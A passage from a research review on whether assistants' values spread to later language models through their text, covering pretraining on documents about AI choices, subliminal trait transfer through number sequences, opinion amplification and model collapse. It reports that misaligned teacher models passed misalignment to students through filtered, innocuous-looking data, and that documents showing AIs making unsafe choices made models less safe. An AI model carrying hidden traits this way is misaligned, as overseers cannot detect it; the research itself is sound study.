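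They also tested whether an assistant could use a principle that appeared only in its pretraining data. They removed from the post-training data every dialogue that cited a particular article of their constitution. The model with reflections still cited the missing articles, on average at 21 per cent of its usual rate. The model without reflections never cited them.

The effect on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training dialogues matched the persona in the reflections. Minder and colleagues had the Qwen model write matching answers to 300,000 prompts, and the benefit did not appear when they kept the source datasets' original answers instead. Nine in ten of the prompts came from WildChat, where ChatGPT wrote the answers, so dialogues in ChatGPT's words failed to bring out values that the model had learned from Qwen's text. By the same reasoning, such dialogues might be especially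 good at bringing out values learned from ChatGPT's text. Distillation from ChatGPT could then amplify any values passed on through contamination, making the effects of distillation and contamination even harder to separate.

The animal-welfare documents had a large effect that faded quickly. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animals, the model trained on them scored 76.8 per cent, while a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with a similar message scored 40.4 per cent. After training on 5,000 ordinary dialogues unrelated to animals, the models scored 52.2 and 51.7 per cent respectively. The comparison was uneven because the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens of documents and the second from only 0.19 million tokens of question-and-answer pairs.

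The documents still had some effect. In a separate comparison, also after 5,000 ordinary dialogues, a model trained on animal-welfare documents scored 55.7 per cent, against 44.8 for one trained on urban-density documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded more than the one Tice and colleagues found because they added documents to a model that had already gone through post-training. The dose of documents also differed between the two studies by a factor of about a thousand.

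### Would any model-written text do the same?

Language models wrote the added text in all four studies. If model-written text on any subject shifted values, this would support the contamination claim, but it would also mean that some of the effects attributed to the text's message came from the fact that a model wrote it. Testing for this requires a control group trained on neutral text written by the same language model.

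The four main models in Tice and colleagues' experiment include no such control. The good and bad examples serve as controls for each other, because the same models wrote both in similar forms. The large difference between their effects on the base models must therefore come mostly from what the AI systems in the documents chose to do. After post-training, though, both sets left the model safer than the baseline. The unsafe rates on the article questions were 12 and 27 per cent. Their average is about 20 per cent, which is 21 points below the baseline, and each rate is only about 7 points from that average. Much of the improvement could therefore come from something the two sets share, such as detailed discussion of AI choices or the style of the models that wrote them.

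Minder and colleagues came closest to a neutral control when they replaced the moral reflections with summaries in one version of the smaller experiment. That model followed the constitution about as poorly as one with no added text, although it was slightly harder to trick into harmful answers. This suggests that adding model-written text is not enough on its own to shift a model's values. But the test measured agreement with only one constitution, so it would miss a shift towards Qwen's other opinions. All the models also learned from Qwen-written dialogues in post-training, which could have masked a small influence from the summaries.

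In the animal-welfare study, the same pipeline produced the animal-welfare documents and the urban-density documents, which controls for the writer and the format. The comparison therefore shows that the subject mattered, but it cannot isolate the effect of model-written text, because both models were trained on such text.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also had three models write documents from the same template. Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.7 per cent on the animal test after training on text from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4 per cent with text from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and 37.3 per cent with text from xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Which model writes the documents may matter even when the instructions are identical. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the test and may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing, and each score came from a single training run.

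The controls in *Story Imprinting* show how a missing baseline can mislead. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 chose a charity for future generations over one for people alive today 16 per cent of the time. This rose to 72 per cent after training on stories where elite characters favoured the future, and to 69 per cent after training on stories where elite and other characters took either side at random. Most of the shift came from training on stories about this debate, whichever side the elite characters took. Comparing only with the model before fine-tuning would greatly overstate the effect of the elite characters' opinions. On open questions, training with random assignment had changed almost nothing.

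### From targeted documents to stray transcripts

The added documents contained far more moral content than ordinary assistant text does. Nearly every document that Tice and colleagues used shows an AI system making a consequential choice, and every reflection in Minder and colleagues' corpus comments on the preceding text in light of a constitution. Most AI-generated web pages are about products, recipes or roofing and don't portray an AI character. The summaries that Minder and colleagues used as a control are a better proxy for these pages than the reflections are, and the summaries had little effect on values.

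Chat transcripts are a closer match, because an assistant speaks in them and sometimes takes a moral position. The two large public chat collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, contain perhaps 2 billion tokens. If one conversation in fifty raised a moral question (an invented rate), about 40 million tokens would be relevant. That is less than 1% of the 5.5 billion tokens in Tice and colleagues' main experiments, and about 8% of the 500 million they added in the last stage of training.

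Writing in the first person may offset some of this difference. When Minder and colleagues rewrote the reflections in the third person, nearly all of the improvement in constitution following disappeared. A transcript in which ChatGPT explains its refusal in the first person might therefore influence a later model more than a news report about the refusal. Tice and colleagues got strong effects from documents about AI systems, but those documents closely matched the test scenarios.

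The comparison also depends on whether a model responds to the share of such text in its corpus or to the total amount. If the share matters, matching the 1 per cent share in a ten-trillion-token corpus would take 100 billion tokens of assistant text about values, far more than the public chat collections hold. If a fixed amount is enough, the 500 million tokens that changed a 6.9-billion-parameter model might change a much larger one too. Tice and colleagues list this as an open question, which they could not answer because all their experiments used one model size.

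## Whether a model's values pass to others through its text

In pretraining experiments, the documents that shifted models' choices were deliberately about AI conduct, while most of ChatGPT's answers are not. Fine-tuning experiments come closer to testing whether a model trained on another's ordinary output takes on its values. The earliest of them were designed to copy ChatGPT's abilities.

### Imitating ChatGPT

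In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies nearly matched the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using three base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. They took most of the data from ChatGPT output that was already public, including about 50,000 dialogues that users had shared on ShareGPT, 10,000 exchanges from public Discord servers, and the ChatGPT half of the HC3 collection.

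Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the answers from models trained to imitate ChatGPT as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the largest model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had learned to write like ChatGPT. The table compares them with a second answer from ChatGPT, which marks the best score an imitator could expect.

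| Match with ChatGPT's answer | Base model | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The copies also produced less toxic text when trained on more imitation data, because they learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT does. Deciding what to refuse is a value judgement, so this is an early case of one developer's norms reaching another model through text. Gudibande and colleagues did not test moral or political opinions.

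Imitation did improve accuracy when the data matched the test. About 6,000 synthetic questions in the style of the Wikipedia test raised the largest model's score from 20 to 27. By analogy, a model should copy a teacher's opinions on subjects that the teacher's text discusses. In later experiments, some traits also passed through text that never mentioned them.

### Traits in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They threw away any output that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student was a fresh copy of the same model and never saw the instruction about owls. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student named the owl as its favourite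 animal 48 percentage points more often than the model did before training. The effect also appeared when the training data was computer code or worked mathematics instead of numbers. Broadly misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment too, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

Cloud and colleagues support the result with a theorem, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise. Under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's, provided that both started from the same weights. A simplified version shows why. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction in which learning the trait moved the teacher and ε is small. For some input, let J be the matrix that records how much each output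 changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about εJΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction

Δₛ = εJᵀJΔ

and the overlap between the two directions is

Δ · Δₛ = ε |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is. Training on number sequences therefore moves the student toward the teacher just as training on essays about owls does, unless the trait has no effect on the teacher's numbers. If the teacher acquired the trait through a small step that reduced some training loss, the student's step will not increase that loss, to a first approximation.

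The theorem applies to one small training step and assumes that the student learns from the teacher's exact output. In the experiments, the student takes many steps and learns only from sampled text, and the teacher's trait usually comes from an instruction. The theorem makes transfer plausible but does not predict how strong it will be.

Transfer depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat as its favourite 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a student restricted to a very simple change in its weights by a common method called low-rank adaptation. With 500,000 sequences, even the unrestricted student acquired the preference strongly, but repeating 10,000 sequences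 up to 40 times did not make up for the small number of distinct sequences. Pretraining changes all the weights, which makes this kind of transfer less likely, but it also supplies an enormous amount of distinct text.

### Why the starting model matters

The proof fails when teacher and student start from different weights. Their outputs then differ for many reasons besides the trait, and the student's J is a different matrix, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be positive or negative. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the need for shared starting weights in terms of internal structure. A teacher's bias slightly changes which numbers it produces, and the student can acquire the bias from that change only if both models share the structures that link the bias to the numbers.

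Developers train their large models separately, from their own random starting weights. If hidden patterns in text could pass traits only between models that share starting weights, ChatGPT's prose could give Claude or Gemini traits only through its visible content and style. The same would usually be true of OpenAI's own later models, because a new pretraining run normally begins from new random weights. Hidden patterns could still pass traits between assistants that different companies built by fine-tuning the same open base model.

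A test of a learned skill is consistent with the strict view. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy, then answered ordinary instructions. A student built on the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent after training on them, compared with 9.3 per cent for a control trained on answers from a teacher that had not been taught to count letters, and 9.8 per cent with no training.

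Tang and colleagues found that the condition is not absolute. They used small base models whose starting weights, data order and training corpus they could vary separately. Teachers learned to favour an animal, and students trained on numbers the teachers generated. The researchers counted a student as a clear case of transfer if it was more likely to name the animal than every control student was.

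| Teacher and student | Clear cases of transfer | Median gain in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia to OLMo, or the reverse | 14% | 2.5 points |

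These rates are all well above chance, so transfer does not require a shared starting point. But transfer between different models was usually tiny, and the medians exclude the students in which it failed. Among the Pythia models, the strongest such transfer often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

The same study found that, in the Pythia models, sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number, in no meaningful order, kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer within a model, compared with 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Some of the signal can therefore lie in word or number frequencies, which would survive when people cut up and rearrange a model's text. When students learned directly from the probabilities of fully trained teachers, almost nothing transferred to students taken from 2,000 steps into pretraining, out of 143,000, but transfer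 did occur in students taken from 4,000 steps onwards. Transfer through number sequences became strong much later. Assistant text that a model reads early in pretraining may therefore pass on little in this way.

### Paraphrases, answers and selection

Web pages consist mostly of prose, so Gisler and colleagues tested whether a preference can pass through wording alone. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. They kept only paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness and that contained no words related to the animal, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. Compared with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no instructed preference, it named the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often and the eagle 11.1 points more often. Elephants and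 wolves gained about 2 points each, and owls showed no significant change.

The teacher that preferred dolphins also paraphrased sentences that insulted them, and its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. When a neutral teacher paraphrased the same sentences, they had no significant effect on the preference, so the sentences' meaning hardly mattered. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the basic experiment with a Llama model and a preference for tigers. Both studies used the same model as teacher and student, so neither shows that wording alone can carry a preference from one developer's model to another's.

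Draganov and colleagues found that preferences can pass between model families through filtered answers to ordinary instructions. The teacher model favoured a target such as the United Kingdom, and a filter deleted answers that referred to it. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators traced the transfer to faint clues in the meaning of the remaining answers, which people and language models could often spot by reading them. This process is more relevant to separately trained assistants than subliminal learning is, because models from different developers learn much the same meanings.

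A model can also pass on a preference by selecting text that it did not write. Aden-Ali and colleagues took existing pairs of answers, one preferred (r⁺) and one rejected (r⁻), and scored each pair with a teacher model:

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Here p is the user's request and s is an instruction such as "You really love owls." If the instruction raises the teacher's odds for the preferred answer from 2:1 to 3:1, the score w is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs acquired the preference, and Tang and colleagues report that this also worked across model families. Developers who use an assistant to grade web pages for pretraining also select text with a model, but they ask it about quality, while the experiment chose pairs specifically to carry one preference.

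### How a mixture of opinions becomes a preference

Favourite animals are a convenient test but a poor stand-in for political and moral opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' majorities gave opposing answers, which left 200, 156 and 104 questions respectively.

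They trained on half of the questions, rewording each in 25 ways, and held back the other half. For each pair of groups they built eleven sets of training data, in which the share p of answers from the first group rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B base models on these sets. If a model's answers match the first group's majority on n₁ questions and the second group's on n₂, its agreement score is

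Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups. The amplification score measures how far the model goes beyond its data:

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p if p > 0.5, and p − Agr(p) if p < 0.5

Suppose 70 per cent of the training answers are Democratic, and the model gives the Democratic answer to 90 questions and the Republican answer to 10. The agreement score is 0.9 and the amplification score is 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

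After supervised fine-tuning, amplification on the trained questions averaged about 15 of a possible 25 points across the three models and three pairs of groups. Much of this probably arose because the researchers recorded each model's most probable option, so a model that had learned a 70–30 split perfectly would give the majority's answer every time. Amplification shrank but remained when they used the full probabilities, and it largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

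On the held-back questions, the models still leaned towards the group that dominated their data, but less strongly, and the lean stopped growing once that group's share passed about 70 per cent. A model can therefore infer a group's opinions on questions absent from its training data. The claim about early assistants depends on this kind of generalization, because no collection of transcripts covers every moral question.

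Adding thousands of general-knowledge questions to the opinion data did not remove the amplification, but a web crawl would dilute that data far more.

### Which training removes a preference

Liu and colleagues then tried to undo the political preferences. They made eleven Llama models with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99 and trained each one further on every data mixture, then repeated this with Qwen and OLMo. The table shows how many of the eleven models no mixture could bring to equal agreement, alongside the average amplification from the earlier experiment. DPO stands for direct preference optimization. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards the better of several sampled answers.

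| Order of training | Average amplification | Llama, not balanced | Qwen, not balanced | OLMo, not balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 17 points | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 9 points | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | 13 points | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | 4 points | 4 | 5 | 8 |

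A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture of opinions removed every preference. DPO on balanced data barely changed the preference, and cancelling a strong one took a clear majority of opposing opinions. GRPO learns only from differences between sampled answers, so it can learn almost nothing when a model gives the same answer in all eight samples and each earns nearly the same reward.

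Models that seem to have the same opinions can also behave differently because of their original preferences. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage changed 39 per cent of their answers when told to ignore the question and give the Republican answer. Those that had leaned Democratic from the start changed only 14 per cent.

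If preferences from pretraining behave the same way, a developer's choice of post-training method would determine whether an opinion learned from ChatGPT's text survives. Supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers would erase it, while later stages would tend to preserve whatever remained. But the preferences studied came from a few thousand fine-tuning examples, and pretraining may instill an opinion more or less firmly than fine-tuning does.

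### Transfer through task answers

The same study tested transfer between developers. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers with opposite preferences and had each answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections with no opinion questions in them. WinoGrande asks which of two things a sentence refers to, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned three smaller base models on the answers: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 2 1B. The measure of transfer is the gap between the two students,

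gap = Agr(student of the teacher favouring group 1) − Agr(student of the teacher favouring group 2)

The gap was positive for every student, task collection, pair of groups and teacher-training method. It also appeared on questions the teachers had never trained on. It was smallest in the Qwen student. Two of the three students were built on other developers' base models, so these results are the most direct evidence that an opinion can pass from one model family to another without appearing in the text.

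This transfer of political opinion is hard to reconcile with *Beyond Owls*, where the Nemotron student learned nothing about counting letters. A lean towards one political group may be much easier to pass on than a skill, because it requires only a small overall shift. A simpler explanation could account for part of the gap. The opinion questions offer numbered options along a scale, and a teacher trained to agree with one group may have learned to choose low or high numbers. A student could copy that habit from the multiple-choice tasks and appear to have copied an opinion. The researchers concluded that numbered labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the mathematics problems have no options. Shuffling the order of the options in the opinion test would show how much the labels contribute.

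The design also favours a positive result. All of the student's training text came from a single teacher, and the student was compared with one whose teacher had the opposite opinions. A model trained on web text would learn from many sources, most of them more moderate than either teacher.

### Compatibility between teacher and student

The origin of model-written text also affects how much a student model gains in ability. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small Qwen2.5 base model on text from several source models, each of which wrote about 5 million tokens without a prompt. The student's own text improved its scores on reasoning, mathematics and code the most. Text from a larger Qwen2.5 model came next, followed by text from Qwen3 8B, which is more capable but had a different training recipe. Text from a Llama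 model of similar size helped least and often lowered the scores.

Alemohammad and colleagues tried to explain the ranking by how probable the student found each text. But at one sampling setting, Qwen's and Llama's texts were almost equally probable to the student and had opposite effects. Qwen's text also did not help a Llama student more than Llama's own text did, so it was not simply better text. The researchers conclude that a text's usefulness depends on the pairing of writer and student, and that a shared lineage matters more than the writer's ability.

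This experiment did not measure values. If values passed between models the way abilities did, assistants would learn least from other developers' text, which would weaken the contamination claim. But text that fails to improve a model's arithmetic may still change its opinions. The text also came from base models writing without a prompt, so it contained little of an assistant's character.

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that social bias rose in student models from three model families, where each student had a teacher from its own family.

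### From one teacher to a web crawl

In most of these experiments, a fully pretrained student trained briefly, and only on text from one teacher that researchers had given an unusual trait. A web crawl mixes text from many assistants into a far larger amount of human writing, and a new model trains on it while still learning the language.

Dilution is the easiest difference to estimate. Take a question that some of the corpus addresses, and let h be the share of human text that gives a certain answer. If assistant k wrote a share sₖ of the relevant text and gives that answer with frequency aₖ, then the share of the whole corpus that gives it changes by

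shift = Σ sₖ (aₖ − h)

Suppose people are evenly divided between two answers to a question, and ChatGPT wrote 2 per cent of the relevant text and gives the first answer 90 per cent of the time. That answer's share of the text rises from 50 to 50.8 per cent. If another assistant wrote 1 per cent and gives the first answer only 10 per cent of the time, the share falls back to 50.4 per cent. Opinions peculiar to one assistant therefore partly cancel out, while opinions that all assistants share add up.

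Amplification could make even such a small shift matter. A model that always gave its most probable answer would give an answer with a 50.8 per cent share every time. If people had been divided 60 to 40 against that answer, the same 2 per cent of ChatGPT text would raise its share only to 41 per cent, and the model would still give the majority's answer. On this reasoning, contamination would have most influence where human opinion is closely divided but the early assistants strongly favoured one answer. Subliminal signals are less likely to survive the mixture, since models with different starting weights encode the same trait differently.

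The calculation treats every document as equally influential. The true shift could be larger if assistant transcripts influence the model more than other documents do, as the persona account predicts.

An experiment could test this by pretraining models on a corpus that ends before November 2022, with ordinary assistant text added at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent of the total. One version would use text from a single early assistant, and another would use text from a mixture of assistants. A third would instead use human answers to the same questions, to separate the effect of the author from that of the subject. HC3 already pairs human and ChatGPT answers, but it is too small for the higher percentages. The three versions at three percentages, plus a corpus with nothing added, make ten conditions, or 30 training runs with three sets of random starting weights each.

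All of the models would then need the same post-training on human-written dialogues, because dialogues from an assistant would reintroduce distillation. The researchers would ask the models moral and political questions before and after post-training, varying the order of the options. If contamination passes on values, models trained on one assistant's text should come to resemble that assistant more than others from the same period, and the resemblance should grow with the amount of that text. Models with different starting weights should also agree more with one another after training on the assistant's text than after training on the human answers. Repeating the experiment without the answers that express opinions would show whether the assistant passes on its values through what it says or through how it writes.

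## Repeated training on model output

Most experiments on passing values through text test a single step, from one teacher model to one student model. On the web, this step repeats, because later models train on ChatGPT's answers and then generate text that ends up in the training data of still later models. How much of an early assistant's values survives depends on what each generation loses and what its developers add.

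### What models lose first

In 2023, several groups reported that models can get steadily worse when each one trains on the output of the one before, a decline called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) divides it into two stages. Models first lose rare cases (early collapse), and then their output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data (late collapse).

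Chance alone can cause the early stage. Suppose one document in 1,000 expresses a minority view and a model reproduces this rate exactly. If the model writes 1,000 new documents, there is a 37 per cent chance that none expresses the view, in which case a successor trained only on those documents would have no examples of it. Real corpora are far larger, so losses by chance happen slowly. In a simple model of word frequencies, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

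The way services generate text speeds up the loss of less common content. *ForTIFAI* (2025) notes that common methods favour probable text, so even a perfect model's output would over-represent common cases. If opinion divides 70 to 30 and such a model writes at a temperature of 0.7, the minority view falls to 23 per cent of its output. Two more generations, each trained only on the previous one's output and using the same temperature, would reduce it to 15 and then 8 per cent.

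*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that collapse may affect speakers of low-resource languages and marginalized communities earlier and more severely, because their text is already rare. Models from different developers could therefore converge on majority opinion without acquiring any traits specific to ChatGPT.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the process by fine-tuning a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They had the model continue each passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for several generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about architecture, but by the fifth generation the continuation described something translated into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in every generation, performance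 declined only slightly.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

Developers keep human-written web text in their training data from one model to the next. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pretrained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, then either replaced the training data with each model's output or added the output to the existing data. The error on unseen stories rose with each generation when the output replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when it was added.

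A simple version of their theory shows why. If each generation adds an equal batch of data, the i-th batch makes up a fraction 1/i of the total, and the random error it introduces contributes in proportion to 1/i². The total is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first model. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total keeps growing.

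Models can lose details even when their average error stays bounded. In a test with images of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the models seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in the language experiment, so accumulation preserved a corpus written by assistants. This is good evidence that it would also preserve ChatGPT's text on the web.

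Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a learner that cannot tell real data from generated data, like a developer without a reliable detector. The learner estimates a normal distribution. In each round it receives a batch of real data mixed with samples from its current estimate, then recalculates the estimate from all the data collected so far. The estimate approaches the true distribution if the real share of each batch is fixed above zero, and even if that share shrinks to zero slowly enough.

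If generated data make up less than half of each batch, the mean squared error falls as fast as it would with real data alone, but it falls more slowly if they make up more than half. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data when 90 per cent of each batch is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99 per cent is.

Other theoretical work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Part of the disagreement comes from the term "model collapse", which researchers use for several different failures. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean error that keeps growing over generations, and a model can avoid that and still gain little from extra data.

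In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) ask when a learner can recover from seeing its own output. In their game, an adversary secretly chooses a language (a set of valid strings) and reveals examples from it one at a time. The learner must eventually produce only new, valid strings. In the replay version, the adversary may also include the learner's own earlier outputs among the examples, even invalid ones.

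One of their proofs shows how this can mislead a learner. Suppose one possible language contains every positive whole number, and each of the others contains the numbers from 1 up to some limit, along with zero and the negative numbers. The adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner should be ready to produce new positive numbers, then repeats whatever it produces. The learner cannot tell whether the repeated numbers are valid examples or its own mistakes beyond the limit.

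Replay, in which a learner's own output returns as training data, does no harm under the strictest standard, where a fixed number of examples must be enough for every possible language. Under some looser standards, it makes an otherwise solvable task impossible. Racca and colleagues also give a successful strategy in which the learner avoids producing certain strings that would distinguish the remaining possibilities. If one of those strings later appears in the data, the learner knows that it didn't produce it. In the same way, if a company's assistant never gave an opinion on abortion, the company would know that opinions on abortion in its next crawl did not come from that assistant, though they could still come from a competitor's.

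### A linear model of values

These theories mostly address whether a learner can recover the original data, and assume that its output follows what it learned. But assistants also go through post-training, which can push their answers in the same direction every time. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) models repeated training as a random walk and finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

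A small linear model shows what repeated post-training could do to values. Put human text at zero on some scale of opinion. Let s be the weight of assistant text in forming a new model's position, A the average position of the previous generation's assistants, and dᵢ the shift that developer i adds in post-training. The new model's position is then

vᵢ = s × A + dᵢ

The table uses s = 0.25, which is close to the 24 per cent of web pages that contained AI text in August 2026 but probably too high for most values. The positions are invented, with the first assistant at 8 and two later developers adding shifts of 3 and 1.

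| Generation | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Gap | Part inherited from the first assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 (25% of its position) |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 (6%) |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 0.13 (1.6%) |
| Long run | 3.67 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0 |

The first assistant's influence fades quickly, but the developers' average shift grows and settles at 2.67, compared with 2 if the corpus contained no assistant text. Repeated training multiplies any shift that every developer makes by 1/(1 − s), or about 1.33 here, because each generation adds the shift again to a corpus that already contains part of it.

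In this model, contamination never changes the gap between the two developers' assistants, because both learn from the same average and then add their own shifts. It can still raise the correlation between them, so a researcher who measured only correlation would report growing agreement. Suppose that, across many questions, the shared shifts and each developer's own shifts have equal variance. Without assistant text, the assistants' departures from human opinion would correlate at 0.5. With it, the variance of the shared part grows by a factor of 1.33², or 1.78, and the correlation rises to 1.78/2.78, or 0.64.

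Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, analysed a more general linear system in which several developers start with private and public human data, then repeatedly add text from all their models. The system settles when each round shrinks any disturbance, which in the one-number model means s is below 1.

Another experiment used 15 generations of three small language models, each with its own private set of science or mathematics questions. When half the training weight went to generated text, the models' errors on one another's tasks became similar. A model can learn a skill it lacks from another model's text. The differences in the linear model last because each developer adds its shift again in every generation.

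### When the imprint lasts

In the linear model, new assistant text replaces the old in every generation. But Vu and colleagues examined the published training data of the Llama, GPT and Phi families and found that developers reuse earlier data when they update their models. If A is instead an equally weighted average over all previous generations, the first assistant's imprint falls more slowly.

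| Generation | Old assistant text replaced | Old assistant text kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 5% |

Shared shifts still grow by a factor of 1.33 in the long run, but more slowly. In practice the imprint would probably fall between the two columns, because newer assistants have produced far more text than the first ones.

Amplification also prolongs the imprint. If training and text generation multiply an imbalance by a gain g, each generation retains s × g of the previous generation's position. At a temperature of 0.7, the gain is about 1.4 for a nearly even split, and the amplification that Liu and colleagues measured after fine-tuning implies a gain of about 1.6. With s = 0.25 and a gain of 1.6, the imprint falls to 40, 16 and 6 per cent over three generations, and a shared shift grows by a factor of 1.67. A runaway shift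 would need a gain above 4, and even then it could go no further than a unanimous answer.

The gain can be much larger on closely divided questions. In an extreme case, models always give the most common answer in their corpus and write a quarter of the text on some question. If 40 per cent of people favour answer X and the first assistants all give X, its share of the corpus is 0.75 × 40 + 25, or 55 per cent. The next models also give X, so X never loses its majority. If the first assistants had given the other answer, X would have had only 30 per cent, and later models would not have given it.

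In this case, the first assistants' answer becomes permanent whenever 33 to 67 per cent of people agree with it. If models write only 2 per cent of the relevant text, the range is 49 to 51 per cent.

### Assumptions that the evidence contradicts

The linear model assumes that text influences a model in proportion to its amount. Tice and colleagues greatly changed their base models' choices with about 1 per cent targeted text, so s cannot simply be the share of AI-written pages, and s probably differs from one value to another.

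A second assumption is that post-training adds the same shift whatever the base model has learned. Tice and colleagues' model trained on bad examples of AI conduct was less safe than the baseline before post-training and safer afterwards, which a fixed shift cannot produce. Liu and colleagues also erased opinions by fine-tuning on balanced answers. Where post-training only weakens an inherited value, s can be multiplied by the fraction that survives. If four-fifths survives, as in Tice and colleagues' main comparison, an s of 0.25 becomes 0.20 and the multiplier for shared shifts falls to 1.25.

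The model also gives every developer the same assistant text. Alibaba, however, used its own earlier models to write trillions of tokens for Qwen3. If a developer's own models supply a weight w of the assistant text, and every developer does the same, the long-run gap between two developers is

gap = (d₁ − d₂) / (1 − w)

If all of the 0.25 weight came from each developer's own models, the gap in the first table would widen from 2 to 2.67. Training on its own synthetic data can therefore make a company's models less similar to its competitors' models.

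### Assistants' effect on human writing

The remaining assumption is that human text stays at zero. If people pick up assistants' habits, some of the assistants' influence reaches the next corpus through human authors, and filtering out AI-written pages will not remove it.

The best evidence concerns vocabulary. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the real ones. In 100,000 English sentences, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings and journalists in 16. The model overused verbs with this meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

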